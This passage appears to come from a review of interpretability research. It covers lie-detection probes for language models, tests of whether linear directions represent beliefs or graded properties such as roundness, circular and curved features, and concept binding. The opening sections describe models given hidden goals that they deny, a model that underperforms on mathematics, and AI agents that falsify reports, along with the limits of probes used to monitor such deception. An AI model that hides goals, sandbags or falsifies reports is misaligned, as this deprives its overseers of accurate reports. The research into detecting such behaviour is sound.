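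von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a character from a novel. They collected 8,916 short answers from three models. In the simplest comparison, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. They therefore also placed the true answers after the same prompt as the false ones. Many of the probes then failed to separate true from false.

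To find out why, they built three further tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood. The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model comes to expect another wrong answer.
- A character's belief. The prompt says that Nora, the character the model plays, privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but not that she will say so.
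- Compliance. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)", which is right but in the wrong brackets, to "[11]".

All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. They were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, which suggests that the data caused the failures more than the method did. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three tests and did best on the characters' answers. This is good evidence that a truth direction can be separated from the substitutes tested, though it doesn't rule out untested ones.

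The most favourable recent evidence that truth probes generalise comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026). It trained probes only on what it calls contextual falsehoods and tested them on introspective ones, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal. Researchers had deliberately given eight models such a flaw. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for five of these models, but only 0.63 for one that underperformed on mathematics. On politically motivated falsehoods, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

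A probe with a high AUROC may still be inadequate for monitoring, where most answers are honest and even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified reports, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. Google's Gemini produced the test cases, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore measured how GLM represented Gemini's dishonesty, and the result doesn't depend on Gemini having a truth direction.

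### When a truth direction would count as a belief

If lying means stating what one believes to be false, a lie detector for a model needs an account of what the model believes. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate on subjects the model knows, coherent across logically related statements, and uniform across domains, and the model should use it to produce its output.

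Truth directions in the middle layers come closest to meeting the first two criteria, accuracy and coherence. They are accurate on simple facts, and those that Poulis and colleagues found handle negation and "and" correctly. But coherence also requires consistent probabilities. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the probe ranks statements.

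The evidence that a single truth direction works uniformly across domains depends on which domains are included. One direction works well for definitions, facts and fiction, but not for sycophantic answers. However, a direction shouldn't have to work on everything a researcher labels as a lie to count as uniform. A model may no longer believe its first answer after a confident user has persuaded it otherwise, and a true statement from a character who is supposed to lie need not conflict with anything the model believes.

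Use is the hardest standard to meet. Steering along some truth directions can affect a model's answers, but the effects were slight in experiments by Ying and colleagues, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues also found cases where a truth probe's output conflicted with the model's answer. If the probe is right, the model may contain accurate information that its answer doesn't reflect. But if the model's answers never depend on the direction, it is unclear why the direction, rather than the answers, should count as the model's belief.

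Role-play also complicates the search for a truth direction, because a model playing a flat-earther represents two views of the earth's shape, and its representation of what is factual can flip during a conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they check it by sampling five answers to each question. This practical definition counts the flat-earther's answers as lies, but it relies on the assistant's own statements to establish what the model believes. If post-training had taught the assistant to repeat a falsehood whenever a subject came up, all five answers would agree, and researchers could mistake the falsehood for a belief unless they already knew about the incentive.

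## Roundness and other properties that come in degrees

A direction for roundness has to order things by how round they are, whereas a truth probe has to sort statements into two groups. A ball is rounder than an egg, and an egg is rounder than a brick, so their projections onto the direction should follow that order. Other properties must not affect the projection, so a marble and a beach ball should have the same one despite their different colours, sizes and surfaces.

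### What the direction has to measure

Jameel and Schockaert (2016), in *Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning*, state this requirement for any graded property. Let p be an object's vector, x the amount of the property that the object has, and w the direction. Then

p·w = cx + b

where the constants c and b are the same for every object. This is demanding, because equal steps in roundness have to produce equal steps in projection. A weaker requirement is that the projections put the objects in the right order. Researchers can check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

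Testing either requirement takes a measure of roundness, and more than one measure fits the word. One is sphericity, which is the surface area of a ball of the same volume divided by the object's own surface area. It is 1 for a ball, about 0.99 for a hen's egg and about 0.72 for a house brick, which ranks them correctly. But a coin 24 millimetres wide and 2 millimetres thick scores 0.43, lower than the brick, although most people would call a coin round. Having a circular outline is a different property from being shaped like a ball, and a direction that tracks one will misplace objects that have only the other.

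Separating roundness from colour, size and texture is hard because these properties vary with shape in ordinary photographs. Many round things are fruit, balls or wheels, so a concept activation vector fitted to photographs of round and angular objects might encode features of orange peel or rubber. A careful test would repaint or resize the same object and check that its projection onto the vector does not change, then alter only the outline and check that the projection does change.

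### Degree or prominence

For a gradable property, Beckmann and Queloz expect the projection to measure how much of the property an object has, not how prominent the input makes it. A language model might not treat roundness this way, because a passage that dwells on an object's shape is likely to continue with more words about shape, whether or not the object is round.

Passages that vary the two quantities separately could tell these readings apart:

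| Passage | Roundness of the object | Prominence of roundness |
|---|---|---|
| A child finds a ball in the grass | High | Low |
| A child admires how perfectly round a ball is | High | High |
| A builder picks up a brick | Low | Low |
| A builder explains at length why a brick is not round | Low | High |

With many objects and wordings, a researcher could fit

projection = α × roundness + β × prominence + constant

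A direction for degree would have a large α and a β near zero, and a direction for prominence would have the reverse. But a direction could easily have both α and β well above zero.

Objects of moderate roundness would provide another check. If a passage says several times that a stone is slightly rounded, a projection that measures degree should stay moderate, while one that measures prominence should grow with each repetition.

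Steering could show how the model uses the direction. Suppose the direction is added while the model reads about a brick. If the model then answers that the brick would roll down a slope, later layers are treating the direction as a degree of roundness. If the model only mentions shape more often and still describes the brick's behaviour correctly, prominence is the better interpretation.

### Shape and texture in image networks

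Image networks are an obvious place to look for roundness because their input shows shapes directly. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described early neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each responded to curves at a particular orientation. Other neurons combined these responses to detect circles. But a circle neuron detects a circular pattern in one part of the image, which is far from measuring how round an object is.

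A network can also detect shapes but make little use of them. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2019 with pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly identified the pictures by outline, while standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, mostly classified them by texture.

More recent models that handle both text and images have had trouble with simple geometry. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues report that the best models they tested were right less than half the time on a shape-identification task. They attribute part of the models' difficulty with visual mathematics to such errors. Newer models have since replaced these, so the score is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

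Both results concern the networks' answers. To learn whether a network represents roundness at all, researchers need a method of searching for it among everything else the network might represent.

### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

In one such method, from psychology, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Nobody tells the participants which properties to compare, so their choices can reveal the properties they rely on.

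Hebart and colleagues used this task in 2020 to derive a short list of dimensions for everyday objects. Each object i gets a list of weights xᵢ, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. In a standard version of the model, the probability that someone groups objects i and j and leaves out k is

P(i, j together) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

Suppose there are two dimensions, roundness and food, and the weights are (0.9, 1) for an orange, (1, 0) for a tennis ball and (0.2, 1.2) for a loaf of bread. The dot products are 0.9 for orange and ball, 1.38 for orange and loaf, and 0.2 for ball and loaf. The model predicts that 52 per cent of people will group the orange with the loaf, 32 per cent the orange with the ball, and 16 per cent the ball with the loaf. Fitting adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Researchers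 name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest weights.

A later, larger collection of people's choices gave 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for them, including "circular or round", "tubular" and "thin or flat". Another list of the human dimensions includes "spherical/voluminous" and "elliptical/curved". People's choices therefore seem to separate several kinds of roundness, as the examples of the coin and the ball suggest. One of the 66 dimensions is labelled "seeing-related, small, or round", so it doesn't meet the requirement to ignore size.

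These weights show how relevant each dimension is to an object's similarity with other objects, not how round the object is. People might give an egg a low weight on roundness because they usually group it with food, even though they can see its shape. A weight, like a projection, could therefore reflect either how round an object is or how prominent its roundness is.

### Roundness in VGG-16 and other vision models

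Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the method to VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each set of three photographs, they took the dot product of each pair of activation vectors from the layer before the output, and treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar. Twelve people then suggested labels for the resulting dimensions. Some dimensions responded to basic shapes, including roundness, boxiness and tube shape.

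To relate these dimensions to directions in latent space, the team predicted each one from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The R² was above 0.75 for every dimension and above 0.85 for most. VGG-16 therefore has a reading direction for whatever its roundness dimension measures. The close fit is not very surprising, because the dimensions came from the same activations.

Mahner and colleagues also used the sums to calculate a dimension's value for new pictures. When they altered an object's colour, shape or background, the values of the relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as the labels implied. This is better evidence for the labels than a set of typical photographs, because an alteration can change one property without changing others that usually occur with it.

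A comparison with people still revealed exceptions that the labels did not show. VGG-16's animal dimension had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. A dimension for string also responded to other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved. The roundness dimension may have similar exceptions. Comparing its values with the measured roundness of objects would be a stricter test than asking people to name it. Overall, VGG-16's dimensions were more often visual or a mixture of visual and semantic, while people's were mostly semantic.

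Roundness could also be peculiar to one old network. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. They recorded each model's activations for 22,248 photographs, used them to calculate how similar every pair of photographs was, and split each model's similarities into 50 dimensions. They then scored each dimension by how closely it matched its counterparts in the other models.

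Dimensions that recurred across models were much easier to interpret. Raters could find no common property in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. About 80 per cent of the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object, sometimes together with its appearance. The proportion based on appearance alone didn't rise with sharing, so if roundness is purely visual, it probably isn't among the properties that vision models most reliably share. But dimensions specific to one model contributed just as much to that model's similarities as shared ones did, so a model doesn't necessarily make little use of a dimension that other models lack.

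A network may also contain the right information but give it too little weight. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) fitted a linear transformation of networks' activations to people's similarity judgements in one dataset. This transformation substantially improved the match in two other datasets. Without it, the networks represented food and animals much as people do but did worse on royal and sports-related objects. Making the networks larger hardly improved the match, and the training data and task mattered more.

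### Roundness in models' answers

For a model whose activations are private, researchers have only its answers. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two models to pick the odd one out. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. All the studies of this kind used the same collection of 1,854 everyday objects:

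| System | Source of its choices | Number of choices | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Answers about photographs | 4.7 million | 66 |
| VGG-16 | Activations for photographs | 20 million | 70 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Answers about descriptions | 4.7 million | 66 |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | Answers about photographs | 4.7 million | 66 |

The number 66 was partly a choice, as Du and colleagues kept that many dimensions for the two models to match the human list, since later ones added little to the predictions. The dimensions correctly predicted 57 per cent of ChatGPT's new choices, 63 per cent of Gemini's and 64 per cent of people's, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The same question didn't always get the same answer, so the highest possible accuracy was an estimated 65 per cent for ChatGPT, 74 per cent for Gemini and 67 per cent for people.

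All three lists had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and technology. Only the human list included "spherical/voluminous", "elliptical/curved" and "tubular", and the colours white, red and black. Some of the models' dimensions concerned shape, such as flatness and elongation, but colour, shape and texture generally had less influence on the models' choices than on people's.

The models may still have represented spheres, because a dimension appears only if it affects enough choices. If a model always groups an orange with other fruit, its choices will reveal little about whether it represents the orange's shape. Du and colleagues make the same point about people, whose choices produce no separate dimension for vegetables even though they can obviously recognise them.

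Answers can also be a poor guide to activations. Du and colleagues tested this on two open models by comparing similarities derived from answers with similarities derived from activation vectors. The two correlated at 0.55 in Llama 3.1, a text model, and at 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images. In Qwen2-VL, the similarities from answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.70, and those from activations at 0.42. One explanation is that the later steps of producing an answer select the properties that matter for the question, whereas a plain comparison of activation vectors counts everything they contain. The lack of a roundness dimension in ChatGPT's answers is therefore weak evidence that its latent space lacks one.

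### What language models know about shape

A model trained only on text is given statements that balls roll, plates are round and bricks have corners, but no pictures of these objects. How far such statements can replace seeing is disputed.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared ratings of 4,442 words by people and by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings were close to people's for properties such as a word's emotional tone, but less close for what people can sense or do with their bodies. GPT-4's ratings were closer than GPT-3.5's, and the study linked the improvement to visual training. People can both see and feel roundness, so it is one of the properties for which text seemed to help least.

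Other results suggest that models can learn more from text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GPT-4's similarity ratings for colours, and for consonants, produced arrangements like those from people's ratings. It presents this as a pattern learned without experience of colour or sound. But if GPT-4 had visual training, as the earlier study assumes, the colour result may not depend on text alone. The consonant result is more convincing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from models trained only on text predicted people's judgements about concepts and matched patterns of brain activity. Its overall scores combine many properties, so a model could score well overall but poorly on shape.

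None of these studies isolates a roundness direction in a language model's activations, so they don't show whether one exists. Looking for one seems practical. A researcher could collect people's ratings of how round several hundred objects are, record a middle-layer activation vector for each object's name in a neutral sentence, and fit a weighted sum of the vector's components to predict the ratings.

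The controls would matter more than how well the direction fits. "Football", "snowball" and "meatball" share a syllable, so the researcher would need to compare the direction with a baseline that predicts roundness from spelling alone. Fruit also tends to be round and tools tend not to be, so a direction for fruit would score well too. To rule this out, the researcher could fit the direction on food and animals and test it on tools and furniture. The direction would then have to rank a round table above a square one, which it couldn't do by category alone.

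### "Round" as a region

A direction can be used to rank things by how round they are, but not to decide which of them count as round. Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, set out in a 2000 book, covers both ranking and classification. In this theory, a quality such as temperature or pitch is a dimension. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, as hue, saturation and brightness do for colour. A property is a region within one domain. *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2017) gives the example of an apple, which lies in the "red" region of the colour domain and the "round" region of the shape domain.

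Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties occupy convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If two shapes are round, a shape halfway between them should be round too.

A direction with a cut-off gives a convex region. Suppose that everything with a projection p·w of at least t counts as round, and that points p and q both pass. For any mixture of the two, with a share s between 0 and 1,

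(sp + (1 − s)q)·w = s(p·w) + (1 − s)(q·w) ≥ t

so the mixture passes as well. But many convex regions don't have this form. "Egg-shaped" might require a projection between two limits, and moving further along the direction would eventually leave the region. The theory therefore allows for concepts that a direction with one cut-off can't pick out.

Jameel and Schockaert tested both parts of the theory on vectors for about 1.3 million people, places and things, which they learned from Wikipedia text and a database of facts. To test directions, they ranked items by numerical properties such as population, date of birth and boiling point. They fitted each direction on some of the known values and checked it on others. The average rank correlation across 73 such tasks was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for word2vec's skip-gram vectors. In one example, the direction for population placed China, India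 and the United States at the top and Malta, Bermuda and Monaco at the bottom. A correlation of 0.32 is still low, which suggests that many directions separated the extremes better than they ordered everything in between.

Jameel and Schockaert tested regions by giving the system several things that shared a property, such as films by one director, and having it find more by their distance from a central point. About 61 per cent of its first five suggestions were right. This result supports the idea that things with a common property lie near one another, but it is weaker evidence of convexity, because a region can surround a central point and still have gaps or dents.

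Shape is hard to fit into the theory because, as Bechberger and Kühnberger point out, it has no widely accepted dimensions like the three for colour. They proposed having a neural network learn the dimensions from pictures. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained a related kind of network on 3,000 simple pictures of triangles, circles and squares in different colours, sizes and positions. The network compressed each picture into six numbers and reconstructed the picture from them. Shaikh and colleagues assigned one number each to colour, size, shape and position, and left the other two for any remaining information. For each label, such as "circle", the network learned an average and a spread for the corresponding number.

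The labels contained no information about order, but the network placed medium between small and large, and centre between top and bottom. With more colours, it arranged them in rainbow order. The values of a graded property can therefore end up in order along an axis simply because similar pictures get similar numbers.

On the shape axis, triangles averaged −0.49, circles 0.09 and squares 0.64, with spreads of less than 0.1. The network classified every test shape correctly, but a projection onto this axis would be useless as a measure of roundness, because shapes get rounder from the triangles to the circles and then less round from the circles to the squares. As a detector of circles, the projection would have an AUROC of about 0.5, since all the triangles score lower than the circles and all the squares score higher.

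Shaikh and colleagues had allowed only one axis for shape, so one of the three shapes had to lie between the other two. With two axes, the network could have put the shapes at the corners of a triangle, and some direction would have separated the circles from the other shapes. A large model has thousands of dimensions, so this limit does not apply to it. The small network still shows that a concept can occupy a compact, convex region, and a model can recognise it without error, even when no available direction runs from less round to more round.

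## Concepts that one fixed direction cannot capture

The small network that learned triangles, circles and squares had no direction for roundness, but it had only one axis for shape. In much larger networks, researchers have also found concepts that don't fit a single direction. Whether these findings refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined.

### The strong and weak hypotheses

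In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished the strong hypothesis that all the features a network uses are directions from the weak hypothesis that some of them are. A single clear exception refutes the strong hypothesis. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak one is much harder to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that feature.

Supporting examples also prove little. A direction for gender is no evidence of a direction for months, and a result from one model may not hold for its successor. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers test a hypothesis about it. If the weak version is read literally, the "mine" and "theirs" directions in the Othello network are enough to confirm it, but it then implies almost nothing about any other feature.

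Their remedy is to test one feature at a time, in a fixed model, layer and dataset. The researcher gives every input x a label y(x), and chooses a measure of error ℓ and a tolerance ε. If a(x) is the activation vector, the feature is linearly represented when some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average of ℓ(W a(x) + b, y(x)) over the dataset ≤ ε

If we measure error as the share of wrong answers and allow up to 5 per cent, one fixed direction in the Othello network can capture whether a disc is "mine or theirs", but not whether it is "black or white".

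### Days and months on circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exceptions to the strong hypothesis. The researchers first had to rule out features that only appear to need two dimensions. A place's location, for example, has two coordinates, but latitude and longitude could be two separate features. They therefore called a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Real activations meet this standard only approximately, so the researchers scored how close each candidate came to meeting it.

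To look for concepts that need more than one direction, Engels and colleagues took the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped those with high cosine similarity, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months did the same in those from another. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. GPT-2's three circles all scored among the top 30 of 1,000 groups. They couldn't explain why they found so few other features of this kind.

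An idealised version puts the day that comes k days after Monday at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62, when projected onto the Monday direction. Other directions can give all seven days different values, but none can keep every pair of neighbours close and in order, because a week has no first or last day to put at the ends of a line.

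A fixed offset also fails to capture the relation "the next day". When the days of the week lie on a circle, moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees, so the direction of the step depends on the starting day. Seven steps lead back to the starting point, so their sum and average are both zero. A researcher who computed a difference in means for "the next day" would therefore get zero, although the relation is perfectly regular.

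Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with these circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle in its activations without being able to do arithmetic with it.

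For the two larger models, they trained a linear probe to predict a day's two coordinates on the circle from its activations. They then moved the point from one day to another, such as from Monday to Thursday, and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about Thursday. When they placed points inside or outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. Mistral's activations for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, and those for "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

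### Why a plane is still linear

Engels and colleagues agree that these features are linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a flat plane. They propose writing an activation vector as

a = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span a small flat subspace. An ordinary feature needs one number and one column, while the day of the week needs two of each. This gives up the idea that every feature occupies one dimension, but it keeps the idea that features add together, which Olah considered the deeper of the two.

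Days of the week can pass Lee and colleagues' test, although their paper lists the circles among the counterexamples. If the label is the point on the circle, the matrix W only has to read two coordinates, as Engels and colleagues' probe did. If the label is the name of the day, W can contain a direction towards each of the seven days, and the largest projection gives the right name. The number of days since Monday, from 0 to 6, fails as a label because no weighted sum of the two coordinates produces those numbers.

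The hypothesis that concepts are linear can be defended on the grounds that a subspace is linear, but only if the number of dimensions is limited. Any 1,000 points lie in some flat subspace of at most 999 dimensions, whatever pattern they form, so a hypothesis that allowed subspaces of any size could never be proved false.

Numbers provide a similar case. According to Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral. A simplified spiral with one turn for every ten numbers puts n at

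(n/100, cos(36° × n), sin(36° × n))

The first coordinate gives the number's size, and the other two place its last digit on a circle, so 27 and 37 share a point there. A probe for size would work perfectly here, but a researcher who stopped at that result would conclude that the model represents numbers along a line and would miss the circle, which is useful for adding the last digits.

### When the length of a vector encodes position

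In 2024, Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores it in a single running vector. They found a pattern that a larger subspace can't capture. According to Lee and colleagues, these networks represented a token's position by magnitude, in layers like those of an onion.

A simplified example has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The network adds the first token at full strength and the second at one tenth:

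- B then B: (0, 1.1)
- B then A: (0.1, 1)
- A then B: (1, 0.1)
- A then A: (1.1, 0)

These four points lie on a straight line. In order along the line, their second tokens are B, A, B and A, so no linear probe can separate the sequences that end in A from those that end in B. The network can still recover both tokens by reading the larger part, subtracting it and reading what remains.

This conflicts with the idea that a longer vector in the same direction means a more intense feature, because a larger amount of A here means that A came first. It is therefore a more serious exception than the circles, but Lee and colleagues list it only for GRUs and give no similar case in a transformer.

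### Concepts on curved surfaces

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, think curved structure is common. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites dozens of studies as evidence, including a 2026 study by Sarfati and colleagues. Its examples include days, numbers, colours and the position of a character in a line of text.

Goodfire's main demonstration uses a small model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley, given the car's current state and a push to the left or right. The pictures' activation vectors formed a thin curve, with neighbouring positions of the car next to each other. When the researchers moved an activation vector along the curve, the car moved smoothly in the predicted picture. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled wherever the line left the curve. Where the line crossed another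 part of the curve, the car jumped to the position represented there.

The car's position is a single quantity that varies by degree, as roundness does, so a graded property doesn't have to lie along a straight line. The experiment shows how steering can fail on a curve, but a toy model is weak evidence of how often this happens in language models. The circle of days suggests that steering can still work when a straight path leaves the curve. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where there are no days. The angle there is 77 degrees, between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that uses only the angle would still pass through the days in order. But Engels and colleagues recorded only which day scored highest at such points, so their results can't show whether the text became incoherent.

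Curves also make sparse autoencoders harder to interpret. Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by the sound of their endings, from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder represented it with 23 units. The units' automatic labels include "words beginning with 'Hor'" and the word "correlation", and none mentions rhyme. Engels and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping similar units before looking for a pattern.

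### Convex regions in DINOv2

Another proposal treats concepts as regions rather than directions, as Gärdenfors's theory does. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The researchers began with the usual method, training a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 units, of which eight could be active for each image patch. It reconstructed more than 88 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

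The directions it found were less evenly spread than one would expect if the network packed in as many nearly perpendicular features as possible. Many formed tight groups, such as the directions that detect object borders. A few units were active almost everywhere and encoded the patch's position.

Their alternative starts from how attention works. An attention head gives each token i a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors vᵢ. An average can't leave the region between the points it averages, so with three value vectors the output always lies in the triangle they form. The layer then transforms and adds the outputs of all its heads:

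output = Σ over heads W_head (Σ αᵢvᵢ)

The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all points made by adding one point from each region. A patch that shows a rabbit might be the sum of a point near the "rabbit" corner of an animal region, a point for its place in the image, and a point for its depth.

On this account, a concept is a landmark or the region around it. Once an activation reaches the "rabbit" landmark, pushing it further takes it outside anything the network normally produces. This would explain why steering stops working when researchers add too large a multiple of a concept's direction. It would also limit what they can learn from one layer, because different sets of regions can add up to the same shape. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments.

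The argument from attention doesn't establish that concepts have fixed landmarks, because it holds for any transformer, including an untrained one, and the value vectors change with every image. It also leaves out the MLP layers. The more relevant evidence is that about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patches at least as well as the autoencoder did.

Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between patch activations left the area where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring patches stayed inside it. This result is harder to interpret, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain the straight lines. The result fits the proposal only if different patches draw on different regions or if real images leave parts of the sum empty. Fel and colleagues present the proposal as a working hypothesis with preliminary support.

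### A monarch is a person

Independent directions for each concept can't express that some concepts contain others. Every monarch is a person, so an activation vector shouldn't be able to move towards "monarch" without also representing a person. A simple solution is to build the narrower concept's vector from the broader one's. If person is (1, 0) and monarch is (1, 1), the difference between them, (0, 1), is perpendicular to person.

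The right angles that Park and others reported between such concepts may be a by-product of whitening, as the section on royalty explained. Lee and colleagues also object to a comparison with random vectors that was meant to support the result. The test is whether (monarch − person)·person is close to zero. Replacing person with a random vector r gives

(monarch − r)·r = monarch·r − |r|²

In a high-dimensional space, monarch·r is close to zero, so the result is about −|r|², and the random vector would fail the test regardless of what the model had learned.

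More informative results come from the middle layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, and allowed names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". For each level of each chain, they fitted a linear map that approximates how the model gets from the narrower concept to the broader one. They then inverted the map to get a vector for each broader concept, such as "part of Japan".

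They tested these vectors on branches that they hadn't used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. To steer the model, they subtracted the vector for the correct parent and added the vector for another, for example to make Paris part of Germany. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, on items that the model could already classify correctly:

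| Kind of item | Correct parent identified | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |

Steering changed the sport a model associated with Hank Aaron from baseball to soccer, but failed to change LeBron James's from basketball to tennis. Steering worked much less well in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models tested.

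The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, so "linear" in the title does not mean a single direction. Maps fitted on one kind of item often identified the right parents for another kind, but mostly failed when used to steer the model's answers about it. A researcher can therefore read the "is a kind of" relation from the model in a fairly general way, but the features that change the model's answers differ between people and places.

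Sakata and colleagues also compared the overall shape of the hierarchies. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text. Part of this gap may come from the method, because only the hierarchies' vectors had gone through the fitted maps.

### A round crown and a square table

Even if round, square, crown and table each had a perfect direction, their sum would leave out which shape belongs to which object. A round crown beside a square table gives

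round + crown + square + table

and so does a square crown beside a round table. The need to keep such pairs together is called the binding problem. A network could learn a separate direction for every combination, such as "round crown", but it would need a very large number of them, and nothing would connect the round crown to the round table.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, defend an older solution, the tensor product representation. It assigns a vector f to each filler, such as "round", and a vector r to each role, such as the shape of the crown. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r, which produces a table of numbers written f ⊗ r. It then adds the tables for all the filler-role pairs.

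Let round be (1, 0) and square (0, 1), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the crown's shape and (0.6, 0.8) for the table's shape. With one row for each entry of the filler, the two scenes are:

| Scene | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Round crown, square table | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Square crown, round table | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

The scenes now differ. To find the crown's shape, a later layer needs a reading vector whose dot product is 1 with the crown's role and 0 with the table's role. The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions. Its dot products with the rows of the first scene are 1 and 0 (from 0.6 − 0.6), which gives (1, 0), the vector that stands for round. In the second scene it gives (0, 1), which stands for square.

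These steps are all linear, but they don't give roundness a single direction. The table of numbers becomes part of the activation vector, so "the crown is round" and "the table is round" have different directions, with a cosine of 0.6 in this example. A probe that summed roundness across both roles would detect that something in the scene is round, but not which object.

The same formula describes the GRU example, where the roles are the single numbers 1 and 0.1. These roles point the same way, so no reading vector can cancel one and keep the other. Zhang and McCoy found a similar result in small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. Linear probes failed to recover some positions in their GRUs, but when they replaced a network's stored vector with one built from fillers and roles, its output was still correct 99.97 per cent of the time on average.

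They also tested six larger models on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Vectors built from fillers and roles explained over 90 per cent of the variation in three models designed to represent sentences, and over 60 per cent in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). To change the subject from "actor" to "linguist", they applied the difference between the two bound vectors to the model's activations. This had almost exactly the same effect on the model's next word as copying activations from a sentence about a linguist.

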